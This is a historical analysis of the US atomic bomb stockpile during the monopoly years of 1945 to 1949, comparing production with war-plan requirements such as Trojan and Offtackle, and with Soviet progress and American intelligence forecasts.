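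The old buildings and the water supply did constrain the laboratory, but it had worked in the same buildings all through the war. After the war, people would accept less danger and discomfort. Two scientists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, had fatal radiation accidents in August 1945 and May 1946 while testing how close assemblies of fissile material were to a chain reaction. Bradbury ordered staff to stop any practice known to be unsafe, however important it was to the programme, and the laboratory developed remote controls for tests like Daghlian's and Slotin's.

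Plutonium was also piling up. Los Alamos purified Hanford's plutonium with ether, whose vapour is explosive, in fragile glass columns. In June 1946 it switched to a simpler and safer process, which, with other improvements, let it turn the whole backlog into metal. The backlog partly explains why the country had only nine cores that month, when Hanford had separated enough plutonium for about 30. But the count rose by only four over the next year, when much more metal was available, and the backlog does not explain that.

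### Operation Crossroads

In December 1945 the laboratory learned that the armed forces wanted to explode atomic bombs against a fleet of ships. The plan for Operation Crossroads included three shots at Bikini: one in the air, one in shallow water and one in deep water. The task force fired the first two in July 1946, and Truman cancelled the third.

The Crossroads tests used about a fifth of the country's bombs but only about 12 kilograms of plutonium, less than Hanford separated in an average month that spring. The loss of skilled labour did more harm. The tests occupied about 150 people, an eighth of the laboratory's staff, for almost nine months. Z Division, which engineered and assembled the bombs, nearly stopped its development work because its senior people were busy with the tests. Its programme for measuring how bomb components behaved in flight barely started before the end of the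 year.

Crossroads did little to improve the weapon. Los Alamos had another type of bomb that urgently needed testing, but it recommended using the Nagasaki type for Crossroads. The military wanted to compare the effects on ships with those on a city, and if a new design had performed badly, critics would have asked why the laboratory had not used a proven one. Measuring a new bomb's performance at Bikini would also have been difficult. The composite and levitated cores that later stretched the plutonium supply were not tested until Sandstone in 1948.

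According to the Manhattan District's history, however, the tests gave a demoralised laboratory a goal and showed that it could still make working bombs after most of its leading scientists had left. The two bombs were almost exactly as efficient as the earlier ones of the same type. Even so, a programme whose first aim was a larger stockpile would hardly have sent its bomb assemblers to the Pacific in 1946.

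### A year without a policy

Groves had expected Congress to settle the programme's future quickly. Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013) describes how the Army's bill lost support in late 1945, after scientists from the wartime project lobbied against it. Senator McMahon's rival bill did not become law until August 1946, and Truman named Lilienthal as AEC chairman that October.

Hewlett and Duncan write that until the AEC took over, the War Department ran the programme on its wartime authority and was reluctant to do much more than maintain it. After the war, the officials who ran the town of Oak Ridge had instructions to plan only 90 to 100 days ahead. When Bradbury sent the AEC a full research plan in November 1946, only one person there, the commissioner Robert Bacher, knew anything about weapons.

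The United States was also proposing to give up atomic bombs. In June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international body would control atomic energy and no country would make atomic weapons. The United States would keep its own bombs until the Soviet Union had shown it was not building any. By September Baruch was telling Truman that he saw no prospect of agreement. The hope of a ban may have weakened the case for new bomb plants that year, though the Army's uncertain authority was probably reason enough to delay them.

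The delay continued after the AEC took over, because the Senate had not yet confirmed its members. The commissioners avoided public speeches and postponed many decisions while senators argued about Lilienthal's politics. The Senate did not confirm them until 9 April 1947, about twenty months after the war ended.

### The advisory committee puts weapons first

The AEC's General Advisory Committee, under Oppenheimer, filled some of the gap. On 2 February 1947 its members closed their notebooks while Bacher read out the stockpile size and production rates. A few weeks earlier, only Groves and a handful of subordinates had known these figures. Lilienthal would give them only orally and to within about 20 per cent.

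Oppenheimer told the members that, as he understood the reports, nobody had really explored new weapons or built a new reactor since a panel of scientists reviewed the programme's prospects 17 months earlier. Yet he was reluctant to put weapons first. He hoped that a reactor producing useful power within a year or two would change the public's view of atomic energy. Enrico Fermi shared this hope but thought the international situation was too dangerous. He wanted more plutonium, a test of existing weapons and work on a thermonuclear bomb.

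Most of the others agreed with Fermi, though more from duty than enthusiasm, according to Hewlett and Duncan. At the end of March the committee ranked weapons work at Los Alamos ahead of Redox and new reactors. These priorities didn't depend on any recent discovery, so the Army could have adopted them in the autumn of 1945, when the skilled staff were still at Los Alamos.

Even then the government did not immediately ask for more bombs. The memorandum that Truman approved on 16 April stated that the supply of atomic weapons was too small for the country's security, but recommended continuing the current production programme. At a meeting two weeks later Groves alone opposed urgent work on new reactors. He wanted only engineering studies until the supply of ore was secure. He had some reason for concern. In July 1946 Britain had obtained half of the ore received between April and December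 that year, and Groves had warned that the smaller American share might force plants to close.

### What an all-out effort could have produced

If Truman had kept the programme on a war footing after August 1945, with no Bikini tests and no exodus from Los Alamos, plutonium would have been the main limit on the number of bombs. The table below gives estimates of how many the country could have had at the end of 1946. The estimates exclude the plutonium in the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs and the last two months' output, which is assumed to have still been in process.

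| Hanford's output in 1946 | Bombs with Nagasaki-type cores (6.2 kg) | Bombs with composite cores (4 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual output, 167 kg | 38 | 59 |
| November 1945 peak held all year, 252 kg | 48 | 75 |

The last column uses four kilograms, the middle of the estimated range for the average weapon of 1950, so it assumes quick success with new designs. It also treats every bomb as composite, including those made in 1945. The middle column leaves out uranium, which could have supplied roughly 8 to 16 gun bombs as well. Ore probably would not have limited production in 1946. At the separation plant's design yield, the higher output required about 1,000 tons of uranium, and the Army had acquired some 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide by the end of that year.

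A reasonable estimate for an all-out effort is therefore 40 to 75 bombs by the end of 1946. Reaching the 103 implied by Groves's forecast would have required Hanford to run at its peak all year and Los Alamos to use less than three kilograms of plutonium per bomb. The estimate also depends on having enough initiators, which is doubtful near the upper end.

If the real stockpile grew steadily between the official counts, it reached 40 bombs around March 1948 and 75 around September of that year. By this estimate, the decisions and delays of 1945 to 1947 set the US buildup back by 15 to 21 months.

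An arsenal of several hundred bombs would still have needed better cores, new reactors or both. During the war, DuPont took 16 months from the start of construction at Hanford to the first irradiated slugs, while the AEC expected new reactors to take at least two years. If the Army had ordered new reactors in the autumn of 1945, they could have started up in 1947, about two years before the H reactor did.

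## How many bombs a decisive attack was thought to need

An all-out effort might have given the United States 40 to 75 bombs by the end of 1946. Whether that would have been enough depends on the decisive quantity, the number of deliverable weapons needed to defeat or coerce a given opponent. Japan surrendered after two bombs, and Truman reportedly thought in 1946 that about six would win a war. Planners who studied the Soviet Union put the number between 123 and 466.

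The number of bombs a decisive attack needs depends on how many targets the attacker wants to destroy, how many bombs each target takes and what share of the bombs reach their targets and explode. If B bombs must explode on their targets, and a fraction p of those sent will do so, the attacker needs B / p bombs. The number also depends on what the attack is meant to achieve, because destroying an enemy's factories does not necessarily stop an army that is already advancing.

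### The Army Air Forces estimate of September 1945

On 15 September 1945, less than two weeks after Japan's formal surrender, General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent Groves a draft study of how many bombs the country should keep ready. The study and Groves's reply both appear in his *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946* (1945). Norstad's planners wanted enough bombs to destroy an enemy's centres of industry, transport and population as soon as a war began, and did not estimate how many a long war would take. They used the Soviet Union as a test case because they expected it to be the only other outstanding military power for the next ten years.

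The planners listed 66 Soviet cities that made 97 per cent of the country's tanks and 73 per cent of its guns, and refined 95 per cent of its oil. The 15 cities with first priority made 86 per cent of the tanks and the same 73 per cent of the guns, and refined 60 per cent of the oil. Attacking the other 51 would have hit another 35 per cent of the oil refining and most of the aluminium industry, but little else.

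The planners set a lower standard of destruction for the short list of 15 cities than for the full list of 66. They thought three well-placed bombs would throw a modern city of any size into chaos, and they assigned three bombs each to ten of the 15 cities, two each to four and one to the last, for a total of 39. For the full list they wanted to obliterate every city, with six bombs for the largest, and arrived at 204. If each bomb destroyed four square miles, 204 bombs could have destroyed 816 square miles, about nine-tenths of the combined area of the 66 cities.

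Each total also included 20 bombs for other purposes. Ten were for bases that an enemy might set up in the Western Hemisphere within bomber range of the United States, and ten were for cutting off the battlefield at places such as the Dardanelles, the Kiel Canal and the Suez Canal. The totals were 59 bombs on target for the smaller attack and 224 for the larger.

The planners expected many bombs to miss or never arrive. They assumed from B-29 records that 75 per cent of bombs would fall within 3,500 feet of the aiming point, half the distance at which they expected the bomb to destroy a city. They also assumed that the first attacks would lose 35 per cent of the bombers, compared with the 28 per cent that the American bomber force in Britain had lost on its worst mission early in the air war against Germany. The share of bombs expected to arrive and fall within 3,500 feet was therefore 0.65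 × 0.75, or just under 49 per cent, and the planners used 48 per cent. Dividing by 0.48 raised 59 bombs to 123 and 224 to 466.7, which they recorded as 466. More than half of each total was therefore an allowance for misses and lost bombers.

### Groves's reply

On 26 September Groves answered that the number of bombs was "excessive" because the planners had underrated the bomb. He did not question the list of cities or the expected losses. He wrote that the planners should have assumed each bomb destroyed at least twice as large an area, and that a city did not have to be totally destroyed to stop working. Concrete buildings in Hiroshima were still standing, but their interiors had burned out, leaving them unusable for a long time.

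An analysis of aerial photographs attached to the study partly supported him. The analysts found almost total destruction over four square miles of Hiroshima, but calculated that the bomb would have damaged ordinary industrial buildings over 10.7 square miles if the city had been built up that far. They could see damage to only five of 48 concrete buildings in the destroyed area, though they warned that photographs could not show the insides.

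Groves did not give his own figure. The table below shows how the totals change if each bomb destroys twice the area, so that each city needs half as many, or if each city needs just one successful bomb. Both calculations keep the 20 extra bombs and the 48 per cent.

| Assumption | Total for 15 cities | Total for 66 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Army Air Forces estimate | 123 | 466 |
| Half as many bombs per city | 82 | 254 |
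| One successful bomb per city | 73 | 179 |

If the stockpile grew steadily between the official counts, it reached 73 bombs in about September 1948 and 123 in about February 1949. The argument over bombs per city therefore changes the date for the smaller attack by only five months, because production was rising so fast by then. For an attack on all 66 cities, it moves the date by two years, from about July 1949, when the stockpile reached 179, to about July 1951, when it reached 466.

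### The war plans of 1946 to 1949

The next studies included little about how many bombs an attack would need. An early plan called Pincher placed the most critical Soviet targets around Moscow and in the Caucasus. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, Pincher contained no detailed analysis of targets because the United States knew too little about the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff used Pincher for planning but never officially approved it.

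Abrahamson gives an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take 400 bombs, in describing the shortage that Truman learned about in 1947. It is unclear who made this estimate or how. At the 48 per cent effectiveness assumed in 1945, 192 of the 400 bombs would hit their targets. This is close to the 204 that Norstad's planners wanted for 66 cities, so the two figures may share some assumptions. The 13 cores of mid-1947 were about 3 per cent of the 400 needed.

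Condit's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* (1996), the Joint Chiefs' official history, is the best source for the plans that followed. In March 1948 the Joint Chiefs gave limited approval to an outline plan called Broiler. Its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe and the Middle East early in a war. The United States would respond by launching atomic attacks from Britain, Okinawa and either Egypt or Karachi. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, objected to a revised version of the plan. He argued that if the atomic offensive failed, the country would by then have lost so much territory and so many allies that it might never win.

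Halfmoon, which the Joint Chiefs approved for planning on 19 May 1948, was the first joint emergency war plan. Bombers were to start the air offensive within 15 days of war breaking out. Condit gives no number of bombs or cities for Halfmoon. Halfmoon's successor, Trojan, differed mainly in having an annex on the atomic offensive, so Halfmoon may not have included a target list. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, did not want to rely on Halfmoon alone because the President might not authorise the use of atomic bombs.

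The Joint Chiefs approved the Trojan war plan on 28 January 1949. It called for 133 bombs on 70 cities, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. The Chiefs concluded that the existing stockpile and the first two months of wartime production would be enough. Official counts suggest that they were right, but by a small margin. The United States had about 120 bombs at the end of that January and was adding about ten a month, so it would have had about 140 by the end of March. The planners may have chosen targets partly to fit the number of bombs they expected to have.

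Offtackle replaced Trojan on 8 December 1949. It called for 292 atomic bombs and more than 17,000 tons of conventional bombs in the first three months. The planners now wanted to slow the Soviet advance into Western Europe as well as destroy Soviet industry, and they aimed for an 85 per cent chance of completely destroying the key industrial targets. According to a briefing by Strategic Air Command (1950), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, Offtackle raised the number of target areas from about 70 to 123. The National Security Council had told the Joint Chiefs that they did not need to plan for unconditional surrender or an occupation of the Soviet Union, so even 292 bombs were meant for a limited victory.

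The table sets each requirement beside the stockpile. The figures from May 1948 onwards assume steady growth between the official counts.

| Date | Study or plan | Cities | Bombs required | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Army Air Forces, minimum | 15 | 123 | 2 (1945 count) |
| September 1945 | Army Air Forces, optimum | 66 | 466 | 2 (1945 count) |
| 1947 | Estimate given by Abrahamson | not given | about 400 | 13 (30 June) |
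| May 1948 | Halfmoon | not given | not given | about 45 |
| January 1949 | Trojan | 70 | 133 | about 120 |
| December 1949 | Offtackle | 123 | 292 | about 225 |

The United States had almost enough bombs for its war plan by early 1949, but it then adopted a bigger plan, Offtackle, which required 292. Three months' production after December 1949 would have brought the stockpile to about 260, some 30 short. The stockpile probably reached 292 in June 1950.

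These requirements are not directly comparable, because the totals from 1945 include a large allowance for losses and Trojan's 133 apparently does not. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, and left the chances of delivery to a separate study. With the 1945 allowance, Trojan would have needed 277 bombs, a number the stockpile did not reach until the spring of 1950.

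### Bombers and crews

For much of the monopoly, the Air Force could not have quickly dropped all the bombs in storage. Moody's *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995) dates the decision to develop a strong atomic bomber force to the end of 1947, more than halfway through the monopoly. Tight budgets then slowed the work.

At a meeting of Air Force leaders on 26 April 1950, Strategic Air Command reported that it had 512 bombers, most of them B-29s and the improved B-50s. Half of them, 256, could carry an atomic bomb. Its commander, General Curtis LeMay, said it could now drop about 70 bombs on the sixth day of a war. A little over a year earlier, it could have dropped about 20, and not until the ninth day. The country already had well over 100 bombs at that earlier date, so the first strike would have used less than a fifth of them.

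An attack also needed far more aircraft than bombs. In the 1950 plan, each aircraft carrying an atomic bomb would fly in a group of three to five aircraft to overwhelm the Soviet defences. The first strike would use 70 bombs. As part of it, 201 bombers flying from Britain would attack 26 targets, and B-36s flying from Alaska would attack another six.

In exercises over American cities in January 1949, crews using radar missed by an average of about 5,000 feet on their first run at a target. The command considered anything within about 5,000 feet of the explosion to be in the lethal area, so an average miss would have left the target at the edge of it. Crews were therefore bombing much less accurately when the Joint Chiefs approved Trojan than Norstad's planners had assumed in 1945. By February 1950 they had cut the average error to about 2,500 feet.

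The command improved its results partly by picking its best crews and training them separately. By April 1950 it had about 80 of these lead crews, each studying one aiming point in the Soviet Union.

### Bases and target maps

Most of the bombers had to fly from bases outside the United States. The plan used eight airfields in Britain. Three of them, near Oxford, had runways only 6,000 feet long, too short for B-29s and barely long enough for B-50s. The fuel pipelines to the bases were not working, and there was little protection against air attack or sabotage. LeMay warned that without better air defences the United States might lose its whole striking force on the ground. The B-36 could reach Soviet targets from North America by way of Alaska, but if it landed there at temperatures below minus 30 degrees, the crew might not be able to restart it.

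Crews also needed pictures of their targets. In April 1950 the command had enough material on only 60 of Offtackle's 123 targets to attack them. For Trojan, according to Harmon and colleagues, planners believed they had adequate information on 30 of the 70 cities. Aircraft would have to photograph the other 40 during the first attacks. By 1950 the command estimated it needed four wings of reconnaissance aircraft, but it had the equivalent of about one.

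An attack was still possible despite these problems. LeMay's staff thought crews could bomb some cities using only radar images, and expected to strike all 123 within 30 to 40 days if the British bases survived. But an attack spread over a month would give the Soviet Union time to repair damage and move its forces, and the planners were counting on surprise and shock.

### How many bombers would get through

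In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs whether the bombers could deliver the attack. Forrestal doubted that air power alone could win a war and was reluctant to spend billions on bombers before anyone had tested the idea. The Air Force chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, was certain that the bombers could deliver the attack. According to Condit, he told the other chiefs in December that Soviet anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet and that Soviet radar gave too little warning for fighters to intercept.

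Denfeld replied that Vandenberg was relying on assumptions the known facts did not support. Both services had an interest in the answer, since the Navy was losing money for aircraft carriers while the Air Force bought bombers. But in March 1949 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which worked for all the services, largely agreed with Denfeld. It thought the Air Force's picture of Soviet defences was generally accurate, but said the information was so scanty that the defences could be stronger than the Air Force believed.

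The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG), a new body that studied weapons for the Joint Chiefs, gave a more careful answer in February 1950. It estimated that if the Air Force fixed its shortages of bases, transport aircraft and fuel, 70 to 85 per cent of the aircraft carrying atomic bombs would drop them in the target areas. It expected the Air Force to lose about 30 per cent of its bombers in night attacks and 50 per cent in daylight. Presumably the enemy would shoot some of them down after they had dropped their bombs.

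WSEG expected a larger share of bombs to reach their targets than the planners of 1945 had. At its rates, putting Trojan's 133 bombs on target would have required sending about 155 to 190, instead of 277. But WSEG also had to guess at the Soviet defences, using two invented levels of strength because the intelligence was so poor.

Losses on this scale would have used up trained crews quickly. If 80 lead crews each carried one bomb per mission and 30 per cent of them were lost every time, they could have carried about 267 bombs before all were lost. At 50 per cent, they could have carried about 160. Offtackle required 292. The command could have used less accurate crews for the rest. WSEG may also have meant losses over the whole campaign, in which case the lead crews would have lasted longer. Still, the number of good crews in 1950 may have limited an attack as much as the number of bombs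 did.

### The Harmon committee's answer

Forrestal also asked what the atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union if it succeeded. The Joint Chiefs gave this question to a committee of two officers from each service under General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee reported on 12 May 1949, about three and a half months before the Soviet test.

The committee studied the first phase of Trojan, in which the Air Force would attack all 70 cities in about 30 days and use up most of the stockpile. It examined seven industries in detail. Oil was the most vulnerable, with 60 to 75 per cent of refining capacity and an even larger share of aviation fuel plants likely to be severely damaged. Steel would lose 35 to 50 per cent of its capacity, and damage to electric power would be negligible. For industry as a whole, the committee estimated damage from the share of city area the bombs would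 hit. It expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by 30 to 40 per cent, though repairs could restore some of that. Of the 28 million people in the target cities, as many as 2.7 million would die, and there would be another 4 million casualties.

Harmon and colleagues concluded that the offensive would not by itself bring about surrender or critically weaken the Soviet leaders' control. For most Soviet people, the bombing would confirm what their government had told them about foreign enemies and make them more willing to fight. It would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The army would weaken later, as fuel ran short and factories failed to replace its equipment, but how soon would depend on Soviet stocks, about which the committee knew little.

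All this assumed that every bomb arrived. The committee also estimated the damage if fewer did:

| Share of Trojan's bombs that reach their targets | Soviet urban area with at least light damage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 7 per cent | 750,000 |
| 50 per cent | 13 per cent | 1,500,000 |
| 75 per cent | 20 per cent | 2,250,000 |
| 100 per cent | 26 per cent | 3,000,000 |

The figures are rounded, which probably explains why the bottom row shows more deaths than the committee's main conclusion. The attack would have done roughly the damage in the second row under the 1945 assumption about losses, and closer to that in the third under WSEG's assumption.

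Trojan would probably not have ended the Soviet atomic programme either. The planners had reserved some bombs for the programme's installations, but the committee found that the United States knew too little about their locations to assign any bombs to them. There was also no evidence that the attacks on the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the programme by chance.

The committee was least sure about morale. It called its view of Soviet reactions an informed opinion on a controversial subject, and the Joint Chiefs repeated that warning when they sent the report to the Secretary of Defense in July. The estimate of industrial damage was also uncertain, because the committee lacked recent information on many Soviet factories. But it had strong evidence that bombing could fail to stop a war economy, since Germany had maintained, and in some cases increased, its output of essential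 war materials under Allied bombing until 1944. The committee expected Soviet workers to make repairs too, though less efficiently than the Germans had.

Harmon's committee still called atomic weapons the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and thought their early use would save many Allied lives. It recommended every reasonable effort to deliver as many as possible. LeMay made a similar case in April 1950, when he told Air Force leaders that his command could probably guarantee "ultimate victory" if war came that year or the next. The two judgements are compatible, because the committee also expected the bombing to help the Allies win a longer war, though it doubted that the bombing alone would be decisive.

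Later arsenals could do far more damage. An undated WSEG briefing estimated that American atomic offensives would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc and destroy 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities. WSEG asked nine outside experts, including social scientists and psychologists, whether the Soviet Union would keep fighting after that, but found no basis for a numerical estimate.

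## How long the American lead lasted and why it was not pressed

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, one month and 13 days, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. For most of that time the United States had far fewer bombs than its planners thought a war would require. The table below shows how much time was left in the monopoly when the stockpile reached 50 bombs (the 1948 count), 133 (the Trojan war plan) and 466 (the larger 1945 estimate). The figures assume steady growth between the official counts and are given for three possible dates of those counts.

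| Bombs | If counts are for 30 June | If for 30 September | If for 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 133 | just under 6 months | under 3 months | none |
| 466 | none | none | none |

The evidence suggests that the stockpile counts are for 30 June rather than 31 December. In that case, the stockpile reached 50 bombs on 30 June 1948, 133 in the second week of March 1949 and 466 in late July 1951, almost two years after the Soviet test. If the counts are for 31 December, it reached 133 bombs 11 days after the Soviet test rather than before it. Production was also speeding up, so the stockpile probably passed 133 somewhat later than the table implies. On either dating, the United States had fewer than 50 bombs for at least 70 per cent of its monopoly.

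The American advantage outlasted the monopoly because the Soviet Union, after testing its first bomb in August 1949, still had to build an arsenal. A better measure than the length of the monopoly is the usable lead, which runs from when the leader has enough weapons to be decisive until the rival has enough to deter it. The length of that lead depends on how fast the Soviet Union could build its own weapons.

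### The Soviet test

The Soviet atomic project became the top national priority after the United States bombed Japan, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a US Air Force Academy report. In August 1945 the Soviet government set up a Special Committee that could give orders to any ministry. Its head was Lavrenty Beria, who then ran the NKVD, the Soviet commissariat for internal affairs. Soviet scientists also learned from the explosions that a bomb would work, an advantage that Steury (2005) calls incalculable in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

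The leaders of the Soviet project chose to copy the American bomb. *Slagaemye uspekha sovetskogo Atomnogo proekta* (Artyomov, 2020), a Russian history of the project, describes the argument over this choice. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa thought the country could never catch up by following foreign work. Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, thought that looking for their own route would raise the risk of failure, and Stalin agreed with them. A resolution of the Soviet Council of Ministers (1946), dated 21 June, assigned a new design bureau to build an equivalent of the Trinity bomb. According to Wikipedia's *RDS-1*, Soviet designers later had a more advanced design, but Beria insisted on the American type because spies had supplied its details and it was known to work.

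The Soviet Union started its first reactor on Christmas Day 1946 and tested its first bomb two years and eight months later. The United States had taken about two years and seven months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to Trinity. Copying the American bomb evidently did little to shorten the time needed to make plutonium.

The test took place at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and yielded 22 kilotons, about the same as the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet government hoped to keep it secret to avoid spurring the American programme. But on 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. On 9 September the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) handed Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity, with an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis (Burr, 2019). Truman announced the news on 23 September.

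### The Soviet production ramp

CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* reprints the most widely used estimates of the Soviet arsenal, by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. The table compares them with the official American counts, aligning the two series at the year of each country's first test.

| Years after the year of the first test | United States | Soviet Union (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
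| 0 | 2 (1945) | 1 (1949) |
| 1 | 9 (1946) | 5 (1950) |
| 2 | 13 (1947) | 25 (1951) |
| 3 | 50 (1948) | 50 (1952) |
| 4 | 170 (1949) | 120 (1953) |
| 5 | 299 (1950) | 150 (1954) |

Each country had about 50 bombs roughly three years after its first test. The American figures in the reprinted table are for the end of each year, so the Soviet figures may be too. If so, the Soviet Union had 50 bombs three years and four months after its test, compared with about 95 for the United States at the same stage. Either way, the Soviet Union needed time to build up production, even with a proven design and priority for the country's resources.

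The Soviet figures are much weaker evidence than the American ones. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) says that Russia has released very little about the size of its stockpile, and relies on officials' statements and American assessments. Wikipedia's figures of five bombs by March 1950 and 29 by 1951 fit the estimates well. Artyomov's figures of 150 warheads for 1954 and 660 for 1957 are identical to Norris and Kristensen's, so the two may share a source.

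The Soviet plan is a more useful check on the estimates. In October 1949 the Council of Ministers adopted a programme to make as many bombs as possible between 1950 and 1954, with a target of 153. The estimates show the stockpile growing by 149 over those five years. Soviet plans often missed their targets, but this one had an almost unlimited claim on money and materials. Its investment budget rose from 20 billion roubles to 27 billion a year later, and the project still overspent it.

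Soviet engineers also had problems much like those at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The gaseous diffusion plant had cost billions of roubles by the time its operators found it could not enrich uranium to the required level. Beria visited in September 1949 and threatened them with prison if they did not fix it within three months. By the end of 1950 the plant was producing more than its designers had planned. Ore was a worse problem than it had been for the Americans. Steury writes that Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the Western allies controlled ores with 50 per cent or more.

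### The usable lead

On these estimates, American superiority lasted well into the 1950s. The official American count was 299 bombs in 1950, against about 5 Soviet bombs, and 1,169 in 1953, against about 120. The ratio fell from about 60 to one to about 10 to one, but the gap in numbers more than tripled. By 1955, according to *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*, the United States had 2,422 weapons and the Soviet Union about 200.

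The usable lead depends on how many Soviet bombs would have been enough to deter the United States. CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, from April 1950, reports the American armed services' views on the effects of an attack on their country. They thought that between 10 and 50 bombs on target would seriously hamper mobilisation and delay or reduce American atomic retaliation. Between 50 and 125 would prevent an immediate atomic offensive, and about 200 might knock the United States out of the war.

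The next table gives the usable lead for three sizes of American stockpile and three sizes of Soviet one. It treats the Soviet estimates as year-end figures. If they are mid-year figures, every lead is six months shorter.

| American decisive quantity | Until 10 Soviet bombs (about April 1951) | Until 50 (end of 1952) | Until 200 (end of 1955) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (June 1948) | 2 years 9 months | 4 years 6 months | 7 years 6 months |
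| 133 (March 1949) | 2 years 1 month | 3 years 10 months | 6 years 10 months |
| 466 (July 1951) | none | 1 year 5 months | 4 years 5 months |

The usable American lead lasted anywhere from no time at all to more than seven years, depending on how many American bombs are counted as decisive and how many Soviet bombs as a serious threat. These thresholds affect the answer far more than the date of the Soviet test does. For a government that thought 133 bombs decisive and did not fear the Soviet force until it reached 50, the lead lasted almost as long as the monopoly, and most of it came after the monopoly had ended.

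These comparisons count bombs in storage, and neither side could deliver everything it had. In early 1949 Strategic Air Command could have dropped only about 20 bombs in its first strike, so a lead measured in deliverable bombs would have started later. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had or could easily build enough copies of the B-29 to try attacking every important American target, but it doubted that the bombers would get past an alert defence, which would make the lead last longer. It also admitted that nobody had made a realistic estimate of Soviet ability to deliver the bombs. The intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented from the CIA's paper, on different grounds.

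Ten bombs may also be too high a threshold. British cities were closer to the Soviet Union than American ones, and an American government might have given up a war that would destroy London.

### Whether the United States had too few bombs

The shortage of bombs is almost enough to explain American restraint until the middle of 1948. The United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union with 13 bombs, and for part of 1946 and 1947 it could not have assembled any.

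But the shortage does not seem to have been Truman's own reason for holding back. He reportedly believed in 1946 that about six bombs would win a war. In May 1948, when the stockpile was about 45, the AEC briefed him on how the Sandstone tests would increase the number and power of the weapons. He replied that this was "enough to wipe out a good part of the world", according to *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a history of Truman and the bomb (Wellerstein, 2025).

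Secrecy is a poor explanation for the same reason. Most officials who might have argued for threatening the Soviet Union did not know how few bombs there were, but not knowing could as easily have made them bolder. Truman, who would have had to decide, certainly knew the number from April 1947.

The Soviet army better explains why the United States did not press its lead. The US Army shrank from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, according to the encyclopedia American Foreign Relations. War planners expected Soviet forces to overrun Western Europe, and General Harmon's committee concluded in 1949 that atomic bombing would not stop them. Stalin therefore had a means of deterring the United States before he had a bomb. If the threat to Europe was enough to deter it, the United States had no usable lead at any point in its monopoly, regardless of the size of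 its stockpile.

By the end of 1949 the United States had about 235 bombs, the Soviet Union had perhaps one, and American leaders knew that their advantage would shrink. If a shortage of bombs had been the main thing holding them back from threatening war, they should have become more willing to do so as the stockpile grew. Instead they built more weapons and rearmed their allies.

### The wrong forecasts

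American leaders may also have let the monopoly pass because they expected it to last longer. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to make a bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant came much closer when they told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. American Foreign Relations says that the Soviet test came 15 years earlier than Washington anticipated, which fits Groves's guess but not the official forecasts of the late 1940s.

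The intelligence forecasts were wrong by much less. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), that the earliest remotely possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. It repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* found that CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 three days before Truman announced the test.

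In June 1947, analysts came close to predicting the date of the first Soviet bomb. They assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor by then and would proceed at the American pace, which made January 1950 the earliest date. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started five months before their estimate. With that starting date, the same method gives August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test.

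Assumptions about Soviet uranium ore misled the analysts. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity was used to extract uranium metal from ore and had no use outside an atomic programme. The shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. Analysts set the report aside because prewar geological surveys showed too little Soviet uranium to support such a programme. Steury considers it incredible in retrospect that they paid the report so little attention.

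American intelligence may also have been watching for the wrong kind of reactor. One of its documents, now in the National Security Archive, cites definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which can slow neutrons in a reactor, but not even low-grade rumours of graphite pure enough to do the same job. The Soviet plutonium reactors used graphite. According to Artyomov, a Moscow electrode factory said the required purity was impossible, and officials summoned before the Special Committee left feeling as if a noose had been taken from their necks. The factory then produced the graphite.

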